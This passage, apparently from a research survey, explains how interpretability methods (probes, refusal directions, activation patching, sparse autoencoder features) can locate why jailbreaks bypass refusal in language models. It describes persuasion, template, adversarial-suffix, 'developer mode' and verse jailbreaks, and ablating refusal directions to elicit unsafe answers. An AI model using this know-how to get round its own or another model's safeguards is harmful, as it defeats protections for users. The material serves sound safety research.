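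The first case looks like a lost refusal, but the first token can't show this. In the second case, the first token reflects the answer's format and doesn't show whether the model is refusing. A prompt written as a poem might cause the same problem if the model replies in verse or begins with a title.

Kumar and Ahuja found that the first token was the same in 102 of 1,018 pairs of refused and complying answers from Llama, and in 82 of 1,504 from Gemma 2. The overlap was rare for most types of jailbreak but very common for a few, so a style for which the first-token measure is almost useless can go unnoticed in an overall rate of 5–10%. LOCA still did better than the earlier methods when they judged the full answers for 50 Llama prompts, but they used the HarmBench classifier, which in their experience tended to miss some successful jailbreaks. Before relying on the first token for a new style,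 researchers should label refusals and harmful answers using the whole answer, then count how often their first tokens match.

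## Testing whether the model still registers the harm

With matched prompts and labelled answers, researchers can test for the earliest failure, missed harm. They train a probe to score harmful requests high and harmless ones low in plain prose, then check whether its scores still separate the two in verse. The hard part is showing that the probe measures harm rather than something that accompanied harm in the training prompts.

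### Fitting a probe

Researchers first choose a token position and a layer to probe. The last token of the request is a natural place to look for harm, because by then the model has read the whole request. They usually try several layers and keep the one that works best. With 32 layers and five candidate positions, there are 160 possible probes, and the best one will look good partly by luck, so researchers should choose it without using the requests reserved for the final test.

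One common probe is logistic regression, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a probability of harm:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Since $h$ has thousands of entries and there may be only a few hundred prompts, researchers usually penalize large weights to limit overfitting.

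A simpler method averages the activations for each class and takes the difference between the two means:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad s(h) = v^\top (h - m)$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the means, and a request with a positive score $s(h)$ falls on the harmful side. The vector $v$ measured at the request is the harmfulness direction.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmless prompts sit at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and two harmful ones at (2, 2) and (2, 4). The class means are (0, 1) and (2, 3), so $v = (2, 2)$ and $m = (1, 2)$. The scores are −6, −2, 2 and 6, and their signs classify every prompt correctly. Logistic regression with a light penalty would rely almost entirely on the first entry, because that leaves the widest gap between the classes. With $w = (4, 0)$ and $b = -4$, for instance, it gives the harmless prompts a 2% probability of harm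 and the harmful ones 98%.

The difference of means gives a harmless poem at (0, 5) a score of 4 and classifies it as harmful, while logistic regression still gives it 2%. If the second entry reflects length, logistic regression is correct to ignore it. But the first entry might equally reflect the phrasing of the harmful prompts, and then logistic regression has learned only phrasing. Both probes classify all four training prompts correctly, so their training accuracy can't show which of them measures harm.

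### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues used the difference of means to test whether Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Earlier researchers had mostly extracted one direction from the last token of the chat template and often treated it as a measure of harmfulness.

They first found that removing the template tokens after the request lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This suggests that the models don't fully form a refusal until they process those tokens. However, prompts without the tokens were also rare in post-training, and the unfamiliar format could weaken refusal by itself.

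To see what the activations track at each position, Zhao and colleagues averaged them over harmful requests that the model refused, then over harmless requests that it accepted. They scored any other request by comparing its cosine similarity to the two averages:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. The two reference groups differ in both harm and behaviour, so the informative cases are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the request, most of these accepted harmful requests scored as harmful, and most of the refused harmless ones scored as harmless. At the last template token the pattern reversed and the score matched the model's behaviour, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.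 Zhao and colleagues also tried the neighbouring tokens, but the score matched harm for both kinds of request in all three models only at the last request token.

In the harmless half of this test, the requests that the models refused came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words such as "kill". The harmless reference group also included XSTest questions, so the low scores may partly reflect that dataset's style. The harmful half is more convincing because the requests that the models accepted came largely from a different collection than the harmful reference group did.

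The harmfulness and refusal directions were also only weakly similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2. For comparison, the average similarity to the refusal direction was 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for requests it accepted.

A low cosine is weak evidence on its own, though. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that in four open-weight models, activations at the template token where the model commits to an answer vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At ordinary words, the figure was above 33 in the three models with a comparison. In OLMo-3, even directions known to carry moral content overlapped with the other moral directions at that token less than a random baseline did, so a small overlap there cannot show that a direction lacks moral content. Zhao and colleagues compared a direction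 from that kind of token with one from the end of the request, so the difference between them may come partly from the token positions.

The *reply-inversion test* is better evidence because it changes the model's answer. It follows each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. A harmless request should therefore get "No", which is normally a refusing word. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to flip the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The two directions therefore push the answer opposite ways, although both can make a model refuse an ordinary harmless request.

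Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template. Adding the refusal direction at the template could directly raise the probability of "No" and hide any change in the model's judgement. They had first tried adding the refusal direction only to the tokens before the question in Qwen2, and it had almost no effect. That comparison is fairer because both directions are added to the same tokens, and it also suggests that the refusal direction does not represent the judgement of harm.

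*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds a similar separation in attacks spread over several messages. In most settings, directions from the request tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations better than directions from the template tokens did.

### The harm score for different jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues turned their score into a detector called *Latent Guard*. It averages the score at the last request token over all $L$ layers, using the means of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests as its reference points:

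$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_\ell, \mu_{\ell,\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu_{\ell,\text{harmless}})\right]$$

Latent Guard counts a positive value as harmful. The test used harmful prompts that the model had answered. Some were plain requests, and the others used one of three kinds of jailbreak. Persuasion rewrites the request with arguments for answering it, a template places the original request inside a prepared scenario, and an adversarial suffix adds a string of machine-optimised tokens. The table gives the share of prompts that Latent Guard flagged as harmful.

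| Model | Persuasion | Template | Adversarial suffix | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.0% | 53.5% | 100% | 54.6% |

In both Llama models, the harm score stayed positive for every successful template prompt. The models seem to have registered the harm and answered anyway, which fits a failure to trigger refusal. In Llama 2, however, 58.4% of the successful persuasion prompts scored as harmless, so the model plausibly answered those because it missed the harm. Almost half of Qwen2's successful template prompts also scored as harmless, which suggests that the same jailbreak can make refusal fail at different stages in different models.

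Verse is more like persuasion than like a template because it changes the words of the request, whereas a template keeps them and adds text around them. A story that repeats the plain request word for word would be more like a template. By this analogy, a researcher studying poems should take seriously the possibility that the model may not register the harm, even if it did in role-play or template prompts.

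One weakness of the analogy is that persuasion may also change what the user is asking for. The example that Zhao and colleagues print moves the request towards education and prevention, so a lower harm score could be a correct reading of a milder request. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier that judges the text itself, flagged only 0% to 17.8% of the prompts in each of the same persuasion groups. Such low rates would be expected if the prompts looked milder, but the rewriting may also have fooled the classifier.

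The figures also cover only harmful prompts. If harmless requests in the same templates scored just as high, the 100% for the Llama models would reflect the template rather than the harm. For Llama 3 and Qwen2, Latent Guard flagged a larger share of the persuasion prompts than of the plain harmful requests that the models accepted. The plain requests probably included more borderline ones, but this result makes it hard to attribute the low scores to rewriting alone. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that zero, the cutoff they chose, may not be the best one.

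Latent Guard can also miss harm because a text differs from its reference requests. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version flagged only 21.5% of the unsafe sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added a few examples from the same category to the harmful reference group, it flagged 94.1%. So the model's activations for these texts already differed from those for harmless requests, but the detector had been comparing them with the wrong examples. However, the improved figure covers only unsafe texts, and a detector given examples from one dataset might also flag that dataset's harmless texts.

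The type of harm matters for the same reason. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the directions for other categories, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. In the reply-inversion test, subtracting this harmfulness direction from hate, harassment and violence requests changed the answer to "No" every time, but subtracting the one for political campaigning from the same requests did so only 32% of the time. A probe fitted on one mix of harms might therefore give low scores to poems about another mix, even if the model registers both.

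### Probes that fail on unfamiliar prompts

Other researchers have found much larger failures of this kind. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of seven Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but it fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two datasets the probes had not seen, AdvBench and the similar HarmBench. Some probes classified almost every harmful request in those two datasets as harmless.

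Wang and colleagues then examined what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using the model, scored 84% to 100% on familiar datasets, almost as well as the probes. Next they had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless requests, most of the errors disappeared. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the innocent XSTest questions. These results suggest that the probes relied heavily on phrasing and alarming words.

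The pattern hardly changed with layer or classifier type. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98% on familiar prompts. Similar accuracy at every layer is therefore a reason to doubt a harm probe. Wang and colleagues conclude that such shallow learning is inherent to probing, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Their harmful and harmless training prompts came from different datasets, so the probes could rely on differences between the datasets that matched pairs would have removed.

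When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models themselves whether a prompt was harmful, they classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in every dataset tested. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the model failed to register harm. The direct question isn't a perfect test either, because a model may detect harm when asked to look for it but not while trying to answer the request.

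Part of a large drop in a probe's accuracy can also come from the choice of cutoff. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a harm probe on AdvBench in a small Qwen model. Its scores averaged 0.97 for harmful requests in the AdvBench style but only 0.49 for the unsafe XSTest questions, so a cutoff of 0.5 would miss many of the unsafe questions. But the safe XSTest questions averaged 0.21, and the probe still ranked an unsafe question above a safe one 79% of the time. This percentage is the *AUROC*, and chance is 50%. A study of verse should report it alongside accuracy, because it can show a signal that a fixed cutoff would hide.

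More varied training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Kwon added harmful prompts from several sources to the probe's training data, the probe caught more unsafe questions, but the share of safe XSTest questions it flagged rose from 12% to 64%.

### Predicting success instead of harm

A probe might instead predict whether a jailbreak will work. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods and 300 harmful prompts. For each of five open-weight models, they trained probes on the activation at the last prompt token, using equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful attempts. Because all the requests were harmful, these probes tested which prompts would get past refusal, not whether the model had registered harm.

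On methods included in their training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two. When the researchers left out one method at a time and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often below chance. The exception was a Mistral model without specific safety training, where the probes transferred better. In an earlier workshop version of the study, which covered only Gemma 7B, Kirch, Field and Casper found that a linear probe's accuracy fell from 93% on methods it was trained on to an average of 64% on new ones, while a small neural network's fell from 87% to 59%.

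Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they accept that their probes may have missed a universal one. Another possible explanation is that the probes simply learned to recognise each method and how often it succeeded. That would work well on familiar methods, because most of the 35 rarely succeeded and a few succeeded very often, but it would give a probe no basis for predicting the success of a new method. In the workshop version, the activations for successful methods clustered by method, which would make the methods easy to recognise.

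A probe used on poems could likewise succeed just by recognising verse if most of the successful bypasses in its training data are poems and most of the failures are prose. Comparing poems that reversed a refusal with poems that the model still refused removes that shortcut, but researchers should also test the probe on poetic forms absent from its training data.

### Control tasks and their limits

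A probe may also succeed by memorising its training labels, as Frank's probes did with shuffled ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They were studying probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. In their *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it appears. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the words. They define *selectivity* as

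$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. For harm probes, this is a reason to start with a linear classifier and to use a more flexible one only if it also does poorly on random labels.

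A probe that detects only alarming words would have high selectivity, because those words accompany the real harm labels but not the random ones. Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question is therefore too strong for harm. Testing a probe on random labels measures how much it can memorise, but can't reveal a shortcut that does predict harm in the training data.

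*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the original control task is quite unlike a real linguistic task, because the best strategy for it is to memorise every word and guess the most common label for new ones. A control for harm should instead use the cues that might mislead the probe.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to check whether its probes detect more than an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. The probes predict whether patching in an activation from the chain will succeed, which depends partly on position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can recognise position. The other shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, so position alone can't explain a real probe's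 advantage over this control. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. A study of harmful requests rewritten as poems could use the same controls with verse form in place of position.

A shuffled-label baseline can be too easy for a probe to beat. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) applies a content probe to prompts in various encodings. The probe passed a shuffled-label test for 14 encodings, but only 2 remained when the researchers required it to beat its score on text that should be impossible to decode. They also withdrew their attempt to use a transferred probe to distinguish a lost harm signal from one that the model had but didn't use.

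### When refusal ignores a readable signal

Zhao and colleagues found that a harm signal can stay readable after it stops producing refusals. They fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores hardly changed.

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar gap in OLMo-3. A linear probe for moral content was 100% accurate at each of 25 stages of the model's training. To test how much refusal relies on this content, Reblitz-Richardson patched progressively larger parts of the moral information from one request into the other in matched pairs. The effect on the model's moral judgements grew with the size of the patch, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about that of a single harm direction. Roughly three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral information. These results come from 42 pairs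 in one model, and refusal in a Llama model appeared to use broader moral content.

In OLMo-3, a perfect score from the moral probe on a poem would therefore do little to explain why the model answered it. The probe has to track the signal that refusal depends on, and only an intervention can show that it does. Even an intervention may not establish how that signal and the refusal are connected. Chowdhury and colleagues changed activations in their role-play study, but they caution that the local effects they found don't prove that role-play changes the answer through its effect on harm recognition.

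### Controls for a probe on verse

Researchers would need to run at least the following tests on the probe before concluding that a model does not register the harm in a poem. The tests assume matched prompts, with all versions of a request in the same data split.

| Test | Result that supports a harm probe |
|---|---|
| Compare harmful and harmless poems of the same form and length | The probe separates them within verse, not only across verse and prose |
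| Include harmless poems with alarming words and harmful poems without them | Scores follow the request rather than the vocabulary |
| Train a word-count classifier on the same prompts | The probe does clearly better, especially on new poems |
| Shuffle the labels among poems of the same form | Performance on new poems falls to chance |
| Scramble the words of each poem | The separation largely disappears |
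| Test on hazard categories, writers and verse forms absent from training | The separation survives |

The scrambled poems serve as a floor, like the undecodable text in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. Scrambling keeps the topic words but destroys most of the request. If the probe separates the scrambled poems as accurately as the originals, it is probably detecting the topic.

Researchers should also train one probe on prose and another on verse, then test both on new poems. If both work, the harm signal has survived the change of style in much the same form. If only the verse probe works, the model still represents the harm, but along a different direction than in prose. This might explain a bypass if refusal depends on the prose direction, and the bypass would then count as a failure to trigger refusal rather than a failure to register the harm.

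If neither probe works, the model may not have registered the harm, or the probes may be too simple or have too few examples. To help tell which, researchers should train the same kind of probe on the same poems, with the same number of examples, to detect another property, such as whether the request is for a recipe or a letter. If that probe also fails, the verse probe's failure on harm is weak evidence that the model didn't register it. The researchers should also ask the model, in a separate run, what each poem requests and whether answering could cause harm. The evidence that the model didn't register the harm is strongest when the probe can learn the other property, both probes fail on harm, and the model can state the request but classifies it as harmless, while people who read the same poem recognise the danger.

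## Changing internal states to find which ones control refusal

A model can encode that a request is harmful without using that information to refuse, so researchers also have to change its internal states and see whether the output changes.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows that features can correlate with refusal without controlling it. The paper breaks a refusal direction down into smaller features and ranks them by three measures of association. The direction consists of features linked to the wording of refusals, but only one of them, which writes the opening token, accounts for the direction's causal effect.

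### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. Each difference gave a candidate direction. They chose among the candidates by intervening on the model, not just by measuring how well each direction separated the two groups, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set while changing other behaviour least.

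Adding the chosen direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B normally lists the physical benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction instead, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful test instructions and gave more unsafe answers. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed for most models, but accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, possibly because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

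Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal, but one of their results complicates the claim that it was necessary. After they removed the direction, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests with no system message, but to only 22.6% with its default one. Something in how the model responded to that message could apparently still prevent harmful answers without the direction.

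The "refusal direction" is named for the effect of changing it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Zhao and colleagues investigated this question by measuring a separate harmfulness direction.

### Several directions and sparse features

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Their search also penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. Removing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than removing directions found by averaging. They also found regions of activation space, which they call concept cones, in which every direction controls refusal.

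Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for directions that control refusal independently of each other. If two directions are at right angles, moving an activation along one doesn't change its projection onto the other at that layer. But later layers are nonlinear, so they may convert a change along the first direction into a change along the second. The researchers therefore count two directions as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected across layers. They report several refusal directions that meet this stricter standard.

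A poem could weaken one refusal direction and leave another close to normal. A researcher who measured only the second would wrongly conclude that the refusal signal was intact. However, a direction found by optimisation may control refusal but play little part in the model's ordinary refusals, because the search can find states that the model rarely produces by itself.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds ranged from safety refusals to replies to questions too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding almost any of them had a similar effect on how often the models refused. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. One based on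 incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while one based on requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't. Researchers who restore refusal by steering should therefore read the answers, because the model may only be saying that it doesn't understand the restyled request.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, gives a more detailed view. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes it as a network that learns to compress and reconstruct activations while keeping most of its units inactive for any input. Each unit, or feature, has its own direction in the residual stream, and researchers try to interpret the feature from the texts that activate it most.

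Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to test how harm and refusal are connected in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They studied seven categories of harm and separated the features that mattered for all of them from those specific to some. The shared features appeared to control refusal more directly, while the specific ones seemed to represent kinds of harm and to act earlier.

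When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features, the refusal features also weakened. The suppression rate was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random sets of features. The probability that the answer would begin with "I", as many refusals do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets. This is evidence that the harm features influence the refusal features. Comparing the two sets of directions could not have shown that influence.

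### Activation patching step by step

Researchers who steer a model have to choose how much to change its activations. Kumar and Ahuja note that too small a change may do nothing, while too large a change can push the activations outside their normal range and make the output nonsensical. Activation patching avoids this choice because it copies activations the model computed for another prompt.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used patching to look for the places where a refusal forms. Their first example is a minimal pair, two questions of the same form, one about making a bomb and the other about making a cake. They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as follows:

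1. In the *source run*, the model reads the harmful question, and the researchers store its residual stream at every layer and token.
2. In the *receiving run*, the model reads the harmless question, which it would normally answer.
3. The researchers choose a *site* in the receiving run, in this case one token position across three consecutive layers.
4. They replace the states at that site with the stored ones and let the model compute everything that follows.
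5. They measure the *outcome*, then restore the original states and move on to the next site.

For a window that starts at layer $\ell$ and token $i$, the replacement is

$$h_i^{\ell+k}(\text{cake}) \leftarrow h_i^{\ell+k}(\text{bomb}), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2$$

Hu and colleagues measured the outcome with a *refusal loss*, the cross-entropy of the phrase "I'm sorry", which is low when the model assigns the phrase a high probability. They also had the model generate its answer, because a low loss doesn't guarantee a refusal. At some sites, patching made "I'm" likely, but the answer continued with "happy", as in an offer to help.

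The words before "bomb" and "cake" are the same in both questions, so the model's states there are identical and patching them can't change anything, as the experiment confirmed. Patching at the harmful word itself had a strong effect from the early layers onwards. This is unsurprising, since copying the early state of "bomb" over that of "cake" is much like changing the word in the prompt.

Patching the next token, a question mark, had almost no effect in the early layers but the strongest effect of all in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following positions and partly recovered at the last one. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the model constructs the refusal just after it reads the harmful word.

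They found a similar pattern when they averaged over 40 pairs aligned at the harmful word. The most effective layers were deeper for tokens later in the prompt. In a larger test with 160 pairs, patching one token across three layers in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave a best refusal rate of above 60% at the token after the harmful word and about 30% at the last token of the prompt.

With a window of six tokens, the last position did slightly better than the earlier one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the prompts being so short that a six-token window ending at the last token also included the token after the harmful word.

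The refusal rate reflects how far a patch can spread as well as how much refusal information the copied state contains. A patch at an earlier token can influence every later position through attention. After a patch at the last token, later layers can still use information from the unpatched harmless question, which may weaken the effect. A lower refusal rate there doesn't necessarily mean that the refusal signal is weaker at the end of the prompt.

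The method also needs some adaptation for verse. The source run would use the plain request, which the model refuses, and the receiving run would use the poem, which the model answers. But a poem may convey the harmful meaning across several lines rather than in one word, and it rarely has the same number of tokens as the prose version. It is therefore not obvious which state from the prose run should replace which state in the poem run.

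### Searching for a small set of changes

When the original request and the jailbreak have different lengths, Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, repeats or skips states from the original request until there is one for each request token in the jailbreak. The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so LOCA matches them one to one.

LOCA then searches for the few changes that bring the jailbreak's first-token probabilities closest to those of the refused request. Each change affects one token and one SAE feature. If $v$ is the feature's direction, LOCA estimates the effect of a change at token $i$ as

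$$d(i, v) = \left[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^\top v\right] \left[(h_{o,m(i)} - h_{j,i})^\top v\right]$$

$p_o$ and $p_j$ are the first-token probabilities for the original and the jailbreak, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much they differ. The vectors $h_{j,i}$ and $h_{o,m(i)}$ are the jailbreak state and the matched state from the original. The first bracket estimates how quickly the divergence changes along $v$, and the second is how far the patch would move the state. If the divergence falls by 0.5 per unit and the patch moves the state by 1.5 units, the predicted change is −0.75.

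LOCA applies the patch with the largest predicted reduction, recalculates all the estimates, and repeats. Each patch replaces only the part of the state that lies along $v$. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors in the early layers.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on requests that the models refused in their original form but answered in a jailbreak. LOCA needed an average of 6 to 8 changes in Llama's early layers, and from layer 7 onwards it restored the original first token in every case. In the other models, at the layers where it worked well, it needed an average of about 9 changes in Gemma 3 27B, 10 in Qwen3-8B and 12 in Gemma 2 2B. Two earlier methods, including the one by Yeo and colleagues, usually failed even after 20 changes, but neither was designed for this task and Kumar and Ahuja had adapted both to it.

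To find out why LOCA did better, the researchers removed parts of it and repeated the test on Gemma 2. The results were worse when they chose all the changes at once, and also when they averaged the gradient over tokens, as the earlier methods do. A change that looks useful at first may become redundant once another is made, so recalculating the estimates helps keep the set of changes small.

In one case, Kumar and Ahuja examined a jailbreak that told Llama to act in "developer mode". Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. The first strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmful requests, at the start of the assistant's turn, and the divergence fell to 0.77. The second weakened a feature associated with requests for code, and the divergence then fell to 0.04. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the jailbreak had suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble a harmless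 programming task.

Unexpectedly, LOCA worked just as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the request tokens at random, which makes such explanations less certain. They hypothesize that most tokens in a refused request carry similar safety information, so almost any of them can serve as the source. If so, LOCA may restore refusal by importing a general signal from a refused request rather than by returning what a particular word had lost.

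### Controls for an intervention

Steering experiments need a random direction of the same size as a control, like the one Kompella and Mahajan used. Experiments on SAE features need a random set with the same number of features. In Llama, random features had a suppression rate of 0.19, and without that comparison the whole 0.51 would have looked specific to harm.

A change to the prompt may also need a random control. When Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B, they added random suffixes of the same length to the same harmful instructions. The projection onto the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffixes but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial one. This showed that adding text was not enough to cause the drop.

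Researchers should also test interventions on new prompts. Arditi and colleagues kept their evaluation prompts separate from those used to find and select the direction. Yeo and colleagues chose features using the same prompts they evaluated them on, because they wanted to know which features mattered for those prompts. Their comparison can show that one selection method finds more influential features than another, but it gives less reason to expect the same features to work on new prompts.

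LOCA selects its changes using the same prompt it is used to explain, and it chooses from an enormous number of combinations of tokens and features, so some combination might change the first token by chance. One could check for this by applying the changes found for one poem to other poems that the model also failed to refuse.

An intervention that makes a model's answers incoherent may appear to repair refusal when it has only damaged the model. Yeo and colleagues found that Llama Guard often gave low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant answers, so they used a different judge and tested the models' language modelling and reasoning. Performance fell only slightly, except for Llama on one of the reasoning tests.

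Steering can also make a model refuse almost everything. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmful requests that it answered, harmless requests that it refused, and harmless requests that it answered. Accuracy before steering was therefore 50%. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with each direction raised refusals to at least 92% for harmful requests and at least 93% for harmless ones. Accuracy stayed between 49% and 51.5%, so the model was no better at distinguishing the two.

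Kumar and Ahuja report no equivalent test on harmless requests. Researchers could apply LOCA to a harmless poem, using a refused harmful request in prose as the source. If six changes also made the model refuse the harmless poem, the fact that six are enough for a harmful poem would be little evidence of why the model had failed to refuse it.

### Sufficiency, necessity and backup pathways

As with Frank's swaps of attention-head activations, copying a state from a refused request into a harmless one tests whether that state is sufficient for refusal, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Hu and colleagues patched only from harmful to harmless, so they describe their evidence as about sufficiency. Yeo and colleagues used the opposite direction when they searched for refusal features.

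The two tests can disagree even when both are done correctly. Suppose that either of two components, A or B, can trigger a refusal. Activating A in a harmless request causes a refusal, so A is sufficient. But blocking A in a harmful request doesn't prevent the refusal, because B still triggers it. If a refusal instead requires both components, blocking A prevents it, but activating A alone doesn't cause one.

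Studies of refusal have found signs of this kind of backup. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), steering through a selected 28% to 48% of the components before the steering point reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of steering through all of them. In two of the four models, the remaining components alone also produced part of the effect (18% in Mistral-3.2-Small and 35% in Qwen3-4B).

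*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods for selecting the 1% of a model most relevant to refusal. The two methods shared only 3% to 6% of their combined selections, yet edits based on either one could make the model refuse. A successful intervention therefore shows one way to produce a refusal, and there may be many others.

Some refusal features may act as backups, staying dormant until researchers suppress earlier refusal features. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on these "hydra" features. If the model still refuses after researchers suppress the main features, they could wrongly conclude that those features had no role in ordinary refusals. To test for this, researchers can block several suspected components together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of blocking each one separately.

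A bypass that works despite such backups must get past all of them. If verse weakens both the main pathway and the backup, restoring either one could bring back the refusal, so neither result would show which pathway the model normally uses.

### Why a successful repair may not locate the failure

A simplified model shows the problem. Suppose the refusal signal equals the harm signal multiplied by the strength of the link between them, and the model refuses when the refusal signal is above 1. For the plain request, the harm signal is 2 and the link strength is 1. The model answers two restyled versions, but for different reasons:

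| | Missed harm | Untriggered refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm signal | 0.4 | 2 |
| Link strength | 1 | 0.2 |
| Refusal signal | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Result after restoring the refusal signal to 2 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Result after restoring the harm signal to 2 | Refuses | Still answers |
| Result after raising the harm signal to 6 | Refuses | Refuses |

Restoring the refusal signal makes the model refuse in both cases because the change comes after both possible faults. Tripling the harm signal also works in both, since a very strong signal can compensate for a weak link between the harm and refusal signals. Only returning the harm signal to its normal level distinguishes the two failures.

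Real patches are harder to interpret because a residual stream state contains many signals. If researchers copy the whole state from the end of a plain request into a poem, they may transfer the beginnings of a refusal along with the harm signal. The model could then refuse the poem even if it had already registered the harm without the patch. Patching only the harmfulness direction is more informative, provided researchers have shown that this direction affects refusal.

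A refusal can be restored at more than one place in the same model. In Kumar and Ahuja's "developer mode" example, two changes at layer 11 restored it, and so did five changes at layer 3. The last change at layer 3 strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature. The failure can't have begun at both layers, so at least one of the repairs was not made where it began.

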